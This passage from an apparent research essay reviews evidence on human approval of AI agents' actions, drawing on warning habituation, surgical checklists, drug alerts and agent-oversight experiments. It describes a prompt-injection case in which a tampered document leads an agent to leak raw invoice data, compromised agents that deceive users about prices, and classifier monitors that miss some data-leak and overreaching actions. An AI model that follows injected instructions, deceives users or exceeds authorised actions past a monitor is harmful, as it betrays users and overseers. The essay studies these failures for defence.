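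*Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014) compared these zip codes with similar ones nearby, before and during the pilot. It reports that the pilot cut mortgage activity by about half, largely because lenders that specialised in risky loans left the area. An earlier version of the research reported that counselled borrowers with low credit scores later had default rates about 4.5 percentage points lower than similar borrowers elsewhere.

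The counselling itself seems to have contributed only a little to this. The researchers mainly credit the lenders, who changed their offers once they knew an outsider would examine them and report to the state. Some borrowers renegotiated their terms. Others chose safer loans because those did not trigger the review, so the requirement changed their choice even though no review took place.

The comparison with nearby areas is better evidence than anything available on the order button, because both groups faced the same falling housing market. But the pilot changed who borrowed and who lent, and adjusting for recorded differences such as credit scores can't fully rule out that the remaining borrowers were the more careful ones. Some of the loans that disappeared would have been good, and a mortgage that a family wanted and could afford counts as a wrongly refused proposal. Residents and lenders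 protested that the pilot was damaging the neighbourhoods, and the state suspended it in January 2007.

The EU's proposed question for agents with a conflict of interest could work in the same indirect way if providers gave up commissions to avoid it. But the Chicago review was slow and expensive enough to be worth avoiding, and its results went to a regulator. Tapping "Approve" takes a second, so providers would have little reason to avoid it, and the answer doesn't go to a regulator.

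### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, spread over three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals ranged from London and Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group. The hospitals had agreed to take part, local leaders had trained the staff, and researchers were collecting data in the operating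 rooms, so the staff may have been more careful for reasons other than the checklist.

Ontario then provided a much larger test when it made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly all reported rates close to 100 per cent. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could easily be chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

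The checklist could still have had a modest benefit in Ontario. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent, which rules out anything like the halving in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients also faced a lower risk to begin with, and its hospitals may already have been doing many of the checks. In the richer half of the original eight hospitals, the fall in deaths was also small enough to be due to chance.

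Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, gave a blunter explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study, saying that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. A hospital that has to report compliance can tick the boxes without the team discussing the items, and staff had only three months to learn to work differently.

That explanation fits observations from England, where the health service had made the checklist compulsory. For *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room*, Russ and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to watch several hundred checks. On average, teams went through about two-thirds of the items. At least one team member was absent in more than 40 per cent of cases, and the team did not properly pause or focus in more than 70 per cent.

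Later results from Scotland were much better. Hospitals there introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay et al., 2019) analysed 6.8 million admissions for surgery. The patients' death rate fell from 0.76 per cent in 2000 to 0.46 per cent in 2014. It had been almost flat before the checklist, dropped fastest while hospitals were introducing it and then declined more slowly. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so a general rise in the quality of care is an unlikely explanation. But the programme also introduced other measures for surgical patients, and the study can't separate their effects from the checklist's.

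A small trial in Norway introduced a surgical checklist to different specialties in a random order. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) found that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, although the fall in deaths across the two hospitals was not statistically significant.

These studies make it fairly likely that the checklist helps when staff carry it out properly, and that ordering hospitals to use it doesn't ensure that they will. Scotland also introduced the checklist nationally, so compulsion alone can't explain why it failed in Ontario. Scotland spent years on training and support, whereas Ontario relied more on public reporting.

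The checklist also works differently from a simple request for approval. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent. The checklist question revealed when antibiotics had not been given, and someone in the room could give them at once. "Approve this booking?" doesn't tell the user what the agent has left undone. "I have not checked whether this room is refundable" would be closer to the checklist, because the user could tell the agent to check before it pays. But a surgical team has several trained people who can correct each other, and the person approving an agent's booking is usually alone.

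### Proof that somebody clicked

Ontario's hospitals could report nearly perfect compliance because a completed checklist is easy to count. A confirmation step is even easier to count, since the software records every click. A provider could show a regulator that users had approved all of its agent's purchases, but the record would look the same whether or not they had read the questions.

The payment rules give firms a reason to care about more than the record. A bank may skip SCA for a payment that falls under an exemption, but it then bears the loss if the payment is unauthorised, so it has to weigh the annoyance of asking the customer against the fraud that asking would prevent. The bank doesn't have this incentive when a customer is tricked into approving a transfer and has to absorb the loss, which is the part of transfer fraud that has grown.

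## What experiments on repeated warnings show

Experiments can show whether people keep reading a question they see repeatedly. Most of the relevant experiments use security warnings, which are a fair stand-in for an agent's requests. Both interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and both rarely signal a real problem.

### Habituation in the brain and the eyes

The usual explanation of habituation is that the brain keeps a model of what it has seen, compares each new sight with the model, and gives little attention to sights that match. This happens unconsciously, so deciding to stay alert may not prevent it.

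In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants looked at 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Twenty of the warnings never changed, while another twenty varied, for instance by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling. The researchers used new pictures of ordinary software as a baseline to tell habituation from tiredness.

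Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as people saw the same warning repeatedly within a day. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. A night's rest restored only some of the lost attention. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

Looking at hundreds of warnings in a scanner isn't much like ordinary life, though. People who pay less attention to a warning also don't necessarily respond worse, since they may recognise it and already know what to do.

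### Three weeks of app permissions

The same researchers therefore ran a field test that measured what people did. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose three apps from what they believed was an independent app store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app required. The students had to reject any app that required permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many forbidden apps.

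At the start, the students approved 13 per cent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the rate was 45 per cent among those who always saw the same warning design and 24 per cent among those whose warnings rotated through 16 designs. The students had seen fewer than five warnings a day.

This is worrying for agent confirmation steps because the task was easy. The students knew exactly what to look for, and more than a third of the warnings contained it. Unlike a traveller refusing a booking, they also lost little by rejecting an app, since the store offered ten each day.

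However, nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app. Some may have kept reading the warnings but concluded that the danger wasn't real (the "crying wolf" effect). That can't be the whole explanation, because ignoring the changing warnings had no consequences either, and students heeded those more. The analysis also covers only the forbidden apps, so it doesn't show how often students approved legitimate ones. The changing designs may have made students warier of every app.

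### Boxes that look alike

People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box showed the person's score until they clicked "continue". Each person also saw a single security warning. For some it came after the first picture, before any score boxes, and for others it came after 14 score boxes.

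One warning, a request for the user's location, closely resembled the score box. About 25 per cent of people accepted it when it came first, compared with about 46 per cent of those who had already dismissed 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a fairly similar request to install a browser extension also rose, though the evidence was weaker. Acceptance of two messages that looked quite different did not rise significantly. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they responded to it no faster after 14 boxes, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the results.

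The test of the different-looking messages was rather weak. One message offered to save a program file, which only about 3 per cent of people accepted even at the start, presumably because they didn't need it to sort pictures of Batman. But *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study that support the same conclusion: habituation carried over less when a warning looked different from routine notifications or required a different kind of response.

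Licence agreements may have had a similar effect on a much larger scale. For *Trained to accept* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording made people less likely to consent, contrary to what social psychology suggests, and so did buttons that pointed out that the decision was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to judge whether people were thinking or reacting by habit. They concluded that people had grown used to having to accept licence agreements, and accepted a dialog more blindly the more it resembled one.

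A lower consent rate doesn't prove that people chose better, since some who declined might have been happy to consent. But people who use a privacy tool presumably care more than most about what they agree to, and the box's layout still swayed them. If an agent's confirmation looked like every other pop-up on a phone, people would probably click "yes" just as automatically. If a regulator prescribed one box for every agent, people would soon recognise it and might stop reading it.

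### Browser warnings since 2013

Browser makers can measure how people respond to warnings outside a laboratory. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in May and June 2013, and reported the share that people clicked through to reach the site. The browsers have changed a good deal since then, so the figures are dated.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox, 2013 | Chrome, 2013 |
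|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In real use, most people heeded five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had made users look more careless, partly because participants felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

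The first two kinds of warning were almost always correct, so their click-through rates roughly show how often people approved something unsafe. Connection warnings often appeared because a harmless site had misconfigured its security, and in those cases clicking through was reasonable. An agent's confirmation requests are more like connection warnings, because "yes" is usually the right answer.

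Design explains only part of the gap between 33 and 70 per cent. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked risky connections to some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Google later tried a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, and the share of warnings that people heeded rose to only 44 per cent.

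Chrome users seem to have given many of these warnings little thought. Of those who clicked through a connection warning, 47 per cent did so within a second and a half. Users clicked through warnings about the most common error most often and fastest, which is consistent with habituation. They opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6 per cent of warnings. Extra clicks seemed to deter few people. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning, yet they did so more often than Firefox users, who had to click only once.

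Google then redesigned the connection warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a version with short, plain text, a bright blue button for leaving and the option to proceed hidden behind a link marked "Advanced". The redesign raised the share of warnings that people heeded from 37 to 62 per cent, but in surveys with 7,537 responses, people still understood little of what any of the warnings meant.

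Highlighting the safer button works for a browser warning because the browser's makers know that leaving the site is safer. If a provider knew which of its AI agent's proposals were harmful, it would stop the agent from making them. If it highlighted the "Refuse" button on every proposal, people would probably turn down more of the good ones too.

Google has also tried to keep a newer warning rare. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, October 2026) announced that Chrome now asks all users by default before it opens an unencrypted site. It won't keep asking about sites the user has approved (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*). Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) had explained the plan a year earlier in *HTTPS by default*. The default setting leaves out private addresses, such as a home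 router's settings page, because they are less risky. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 per cent saw fewer than three.

This was feasible because websites had spent a decade moving to encrypted connections, so warnings were rarely needed. An agent's provider could likewise keep confirmations rare by remembering which sellers a user has approved, but a mistaken second order from one of them would then go through without confirmation.

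### Dialogs that force people to look

If people have stopped reading a dialog, its designer can make the key fact hard to skip. In 2013 Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways to do this. Some designs only drew attention to the text, while others blocked the risky option until the person had waited, moved the mouse across the text or typed it out. In two of the experiments, participants had to install a browser plug-in to complete a task on what seemed to be a third party's website. Those who saw designs that blocked the risky option were less likely to ignore clues that the software might be harmful.

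A third experiment tested the designs after habituation. Participants dismissed the same box repeatedly, and then a line of text that had never mattered changed to something important. Only 14 per cent of users recognised the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues' summary. The designs that held people back made an informed decision two to three times as likely as an ordinary box did. That is a large improvement, but three times 14 per cent is still only 42 per cent. When the researchers varied the amount of repetition in a 2014 follow-up, frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third of its earlier level.

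Forcing people to pay attention also takes time. For someone who answers 2,000 questions from agents a year, ten extra seconds on each would add up to about five and a half hours.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with an alert when a drug they are ordering may interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, even though clinicians are trained and the patient's health is at stake.

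Overriding a warning can be the right decision. In a 2014 study of outpatient alerts, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden about 53 per cent of them. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. The software often warned about a risk that the doctor already knew of and had good reason to accept.

A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the researchers found no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert, and no effect of workload by itself. This suggests that uninformative repeats reduce acceptance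 more than the passage of time does. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to a new alert that was almost impossible to skip. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians who saw the new alert gave up the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group.

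The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. Without a legitimate approval rate, the rise from 14 to 57 per cent would have looked like a clear success.

A companion trial by the same group tested something closer to an ordinary confirmation step. Its new alert, about warfarin and common painkillers, required clinicians to respond before they could continue. They dropped the order after 25 per cent of these alerts, compared with 28 per cent of the standard alerts, which required no response, so requiring a response had no measurable benefit. Together, the two trials suggest that clinicians changed their prescribing only when the software made it hard to continue, and that this also obstructed prescriptions that patients needed.

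### When harmful proposals are rare

People who look at every case still miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to screening airport luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

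Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers in a set of mammograms mixed into their ordinary screening work, where few cases show cancer. They missed 12 per cent when half the cases they were reading showed cancer.

Some of these errors happen because searchers press "no" out of habit. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared when searchers could correct their previous answer, although Wolfe's group later showed that it persisted in harder searches. Giving people a few seconds to take back an approval might therefore catch some mistakes.

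Much of the rest seems to come from a change in how suspicious a thing has to look before people act on it. Suppose that each of an agent's proposals gives its user an impression of wrongness, *x*. For harmless proposals, *x* varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For harmful ones it varies around *d*, with the same spread. The user refuses when *x* is above a threshold *c*. The unsafe approval rate is then *U* = Φ(*c* − *d*) and the legitimate approval rate is *L* = Φ(*c*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *h* is again the share of harmful proposals, *H* the loss from approving one and *C* the cost of refusing a good one, the best threshold is

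*c* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) ln[(1 − *h*)*C* / (*hH*)].

Suppose *d* = 2 and the user only wants to be right as often as possible, so *H* and *C* count equally. If half the proposals are harmful, the threshold is 1 and the user approves 16 per cent of the harmful ones. If 2 per cent are harmful, the threshold rises to about 2.9 and the user approves 83 per cent of the harmful ones, even though their ability to tell good proposals from bad ones hasn't changed.

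A user who weighed the stakes would approve far fewer harmful proposals. If a harmful payment loses £500 and a wrong refusal costs £10, the best threshold when 2 per cent of proposals are harmful is about 1 again, and the unsafe approval rate falls back to 16 per cent. But this user would also refuse about nine good proposals for every harmful one, which few people would put up with for long. Users also see how rarely the agent goes wrong each time they are asked to confirm a harmless action, but they learn the size of a loss only when it happens.

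This problem gets worse as agents improve, because nearly all of a good agent's proposals are harmless. Users of better agents are still safer overall because they see fewer harmful proposals, but the confirmation step accounts for less of that safety. Asking only about suspicious or high-stakes actions would help by reducing the number of questions and raising the share that deserve a "no".

### How long a better design keeps working

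Vance and colleagues' changing warnings slowed the decline over three weeks but did not stop it. If the decline continued at the same rate (measured in log odds, as in their statistical model), students would reject only 55 per cent of forbidden apps after about 160 changing warnings, compared with about 70 fixed ones. At the pace of the field test, a person would see 160 warnings in roughly seven weeks, but somebody who answers 40 agent questions a week would reach that number in four. This is a rough extrapolation, and the decline might well level off, but a three-week test cannot establish that a new design will work for a year.

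Breaks from warnings seem to help for longer than novelty does, at least if the questions stay rare. The students heeded warnings more after a day or more without any, and this recovery showed no clear sign of weakening over the three weeks. A provider that asks for confirmation once a week gives its users far more time to recover than one that asks six times a day.

Because real harmful proposals are rare, software can add fake ones so that users see them more often. Some airport scanners already insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, so that screeners see more threats and find out when they have missed one. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. An agent could similarly propose a wrong booking on purpose now and then, block it if the user approved it, and point out the mistake. But screeners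 are paid to search bags, and someone who only wants a hotel room might turn the confirmation requests off.

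## What experiments with people approving agents' actions show

Research on browser warnings and drug alerts is only indirect evidence of how people respond to an agent's requests. Since late 2025, several teams have studied how people oversee AI agents, mostly with invented tasks and scripted or recorded agents. Some of these experiments measure how often people approve actions they should refuse, and others measure how well people notice that an agent has gone wrong.

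### Four approval screens

The most direct comparison of confirmation steps comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 study. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A tampered document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

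That request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is the file's contents, which a question about only the next step doesn't reveal. The same was true of the passport number hidden in the Lisbon itinerary.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 proposals each, which gave 960 decisions. Half the proposals were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

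- a plain prompt with a short description of the action;
- a prompt that added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient;
- a screen that added the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps in order of time;
- a screen with the same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of the combined consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision | Workload score (higher is harder) |
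|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

As the screens became more informative, people refused more proposals, both harmless and harmful, but they also got better at telling the two apart. The gap between the two approval rates grew from 37 to 62 percentage points. In the threshold model used earlier for rare harms, *d*, the distance between the impressions that harmless and harmful proposals make, rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. If the added information had only made people more suspicious, *d* would have stayed the same.

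Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The third screen added both the user's instruction and the log, so the study can't show which helped. Real users would remember at least part of what they had asked for, so the first two screens may have made the volunteers' task harder than a real user's.

The better screens also have drawbacks. If these rates held in ordinary use and 20 of every 1,000 proposals were harmful, replacing the plain prompt with the combined-consequence screen would stop about six more harmful actions per 1,000 proposals. People would also refuse about 58 more good ones and, at the median times, take nearly five hours longer in total. That could be worthwhile for large payments but would not be for routine emails.

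### Why the last comparison is uncertain

The volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the combined-consequence screen. Only 20 people used each screen, so a few unusually careful people in one group could have produced much of that difference. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that the combined-consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the result is consistent with no effect. By a rough calculation, a study would need four or five times as many people per screen to have a good chance of confirming a difference that size.

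The screen also failed in some of the cases it was meant for. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals whether they saw the log or the combined consequence. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The volunteers may have done better than ordinary users would. They had practised, their only job was to review proposals, and after a few trials they could see that many of the proposals were bad. They also had no trip of their own to finish, so refusing a proposal had no downside for them. Someone whose agent is nearly always right has much less reason to look closely, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But the volunteers were unpaid and a bad approval wouldn't hurt them, so some may have been less careful than the owner of the invoices would be.

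Stating the combined consequence also requires a reliable source. The researchers built a monitor that records the agent's actions and tracks which files came from which, without relying on the agent's description. In a separate test, it caught 107 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so their results don't cover violations the monitor would miss.

When the researchers let the monitor block actions by itself, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions in 120 runs, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. Software that has enough information to write the warning can therefore often stop the action without asking anybody. A person's judgement adds most when the monitor can't determine whether an action breaks the user's instructions.

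### Asking less by setting rules first

Standing authorisations are the obvious way to ask users fewer questions. Yan tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. All of them supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left the decisions to an AI model. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequential action.

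The group that set rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action and 14.5 points lower than the model's, and neither interval includes zero. The rule-setters let through 148 of about 245 unwanted actions, or 60 per cent. The differences imply that people who judged every action let through roughly 40 per cent and the model roughly 46 per cent. All three groups completed most of the actions the task required.

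The rules caused few of the failures. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rule-setters answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent on the rules.

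Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people approved more after setting rules. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the danger.

The result is a reason for caution about the middle setting in Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal, under which consumers also choose criteria first and answer questions later. But "ask me above €300" approves all smaller purchases in advance, while "ask me before spending money" still requires a question for every purchase. Price limits might therefore reduce the number of questions more than Yan's rules did.

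An agent could also learn its rules from the user's past approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only show that the user is tired of being asked. Their evidence comes from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, so it shows how people describe their decisions rather than how well they decide. They also recommend letting people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. A traveller who refuses one hotel may want a different hotel, or may want the agent to stop using that booking site.

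### When to ask

Zhou and colleagues built a model for placing checks in a way that saves time. In one worked example, an agent has five steps. The first two each succeed 70 per cent of the time, and the later ones 85 to 90 per cent. Once the user has verified the first step, the model places further checks after the second, third and fifth steps, so the checks are most frequent where the agent is least reliable.

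In their experiment, almost all the time saved compared with a single check at the end came from catching early mistakes. The extra checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the agent went wrong near the start and about 2 per cent when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. In a booking, the payment usually comes late, so a check just before it would need to be justified by the losses it prevents rather than the time it saves.

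Each check also took 38 per cent less time than the single check at the end, because people had to review only the latest steps. This gives some support to asking people to confirm each part of a long task as it arises. But the experiment doesn't show that people caught more mistakes. Afterwards, 83 per cent of participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, though the researchers did not test whether they did. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one.

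### More confidence without more accuracy

A clearer display can make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each at a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

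The researchers then tried three types of summary of the agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text that linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The ranking is tentative because each type of summary was paired with different questions.

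For the third study, the researchers built the list into a fuller display and compared it with the existing record of steps. People found errors faster with the new display, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent. But the reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements, which could also be wrong, contributed to the rise.

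*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work before accepting it. Thirty-six people each completed six short programs with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests did not reveal, although the instructions said that passing these tests didn't guarantee correct code. People fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

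In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often the wrong kind. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

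Feedback may help people fix hidden defects. After three programs, participants saw which of their solutions had worked, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second half, though some of that could be ordinary practice. Visible failures also made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

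Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects than beginners did (57 per cent against 17 per cent), although both groups were small. This result is most worrying for tasks that people delegate because they can't do them, such as completing a tax form. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful responsibility. Their conclusion weakens a provider's case for making users bear losses from actions they approved.

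### Agents that somebody else has steered

In the invoice example, an outsider had caused the agent's mistake. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice, while using an agent, that an attacker has compromised it. In the study, 303 people used a compromised agent for realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from several CVs or booking travel, and were then asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

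With a single notice at the start, 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside each of the agent's replies raised this to 20 per cent. An alert that stopped the work when a reply looked suspicious, and that participants had to acknowledge, raised it to 25 per cent, but about three-quarters still reported nothing unusual. IT specialists did no better than other people. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings should be treated with some caution.

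The alert helped most when people could easily check for the problem. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 10 to 50 per cent. In a travel task, where the agent overstated a competitor's price to steer people towards one seller, the share rose only from 8 to 15 per cent. This suggests that the EU's proposed question about conflicts of interest may not help much, because telling a consumer that the provider earns a commission doesn't make it any easier to check whether the agent compared prices honestly.

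Many people who missed the attack came away trusting agents more, and some of them took the warnings as evidence that the system was careful. One said that the warning "improved my overall sense of safety". A confirmation step could reassure people in the same way, even if they seldom catch anything with it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites that manipulate their visitors. Each of 22 people worked through 16 tasks, half of them alone and half while watching a recording of an agent at work. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play, or object by skipping the task. People avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than they did alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The biggest gain was for preselected options, like the ticked insurance box on the airline's page,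 which 80 per cent avoided with the agent and 33 per cent alone.

The overseers may not be responsible for all of this gain. The researchers had chosen the most careful of six agents, so some of it may have come from the agent. People also tended to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping protected them even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation, but it also left the task unfinished.

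Oversight also narrowed what people looked at. They noticed slightly fewer manipulative designs when watching the agent than when working alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. A confirmation question about one hotel could also narrow the user's attention, because it prompts the user to judge that hotel without considering the others.

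### Conditions that nobody has tested

None of these experiments followed people for weeks or months. Li and colleagues call for studies that long to see whether vigilance declines, and the field test of app permissions gives good reason to expect it would. Harm was also far more common in the experiments than it should be in practice. Half the proposals in the four-screen study were harmful, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study, and the agent made a mistake in four of the six programs in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

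The participants were mostly carrying out somebody else's task with somebody else's money. Real users would know better what they wanted, but they might also be more impatient because they would be waiting for the agent to finish. No experiment varied who would bear the loss from a mistake, although people might read a question more carefully if they knew that answering "yes" made them responsible.

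Researchers have also not tested a confirmation step required by law. They designed the better screens in these studies to help people catch mistakes. A provider that must ask for confirmation but would prefer that users approve might comply with a much worse screen. People would also see the required question across many agents, which an experiment with a single agent cannot reproduce.

Testing rare harms over a longer period looks feasible. If 2 per cent of proposals were harmful and each person answered 40 questions a week, 20 people would see 120 harmful proposals in about seven and a half weeks, as many as each screen received in the November study. Researchers could plant the harmful proposals and block any that people approved, so nobody would have to lose money.

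## What records of deployed agents show

Companies that run agents have records of what people approve in their own work, but they publish few of them. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose agent Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked for approval before doing either by default. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests.

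### What replaced the requests

Anthropic took the figure as a sign of approval fatigue. Users who were tired of clicking could already confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but this got in the way of tasks that needed the network. They could also switch off the requests altogether, which was unsafe. Auto mode, the company's alternative, works as follows:

1. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files in the project folder, where the programmer can usually restore an earlier version.
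2. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass re-examines what the first has flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

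In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The first pass alone would have missed 6.6 per cent of the 52, but it would also have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions.

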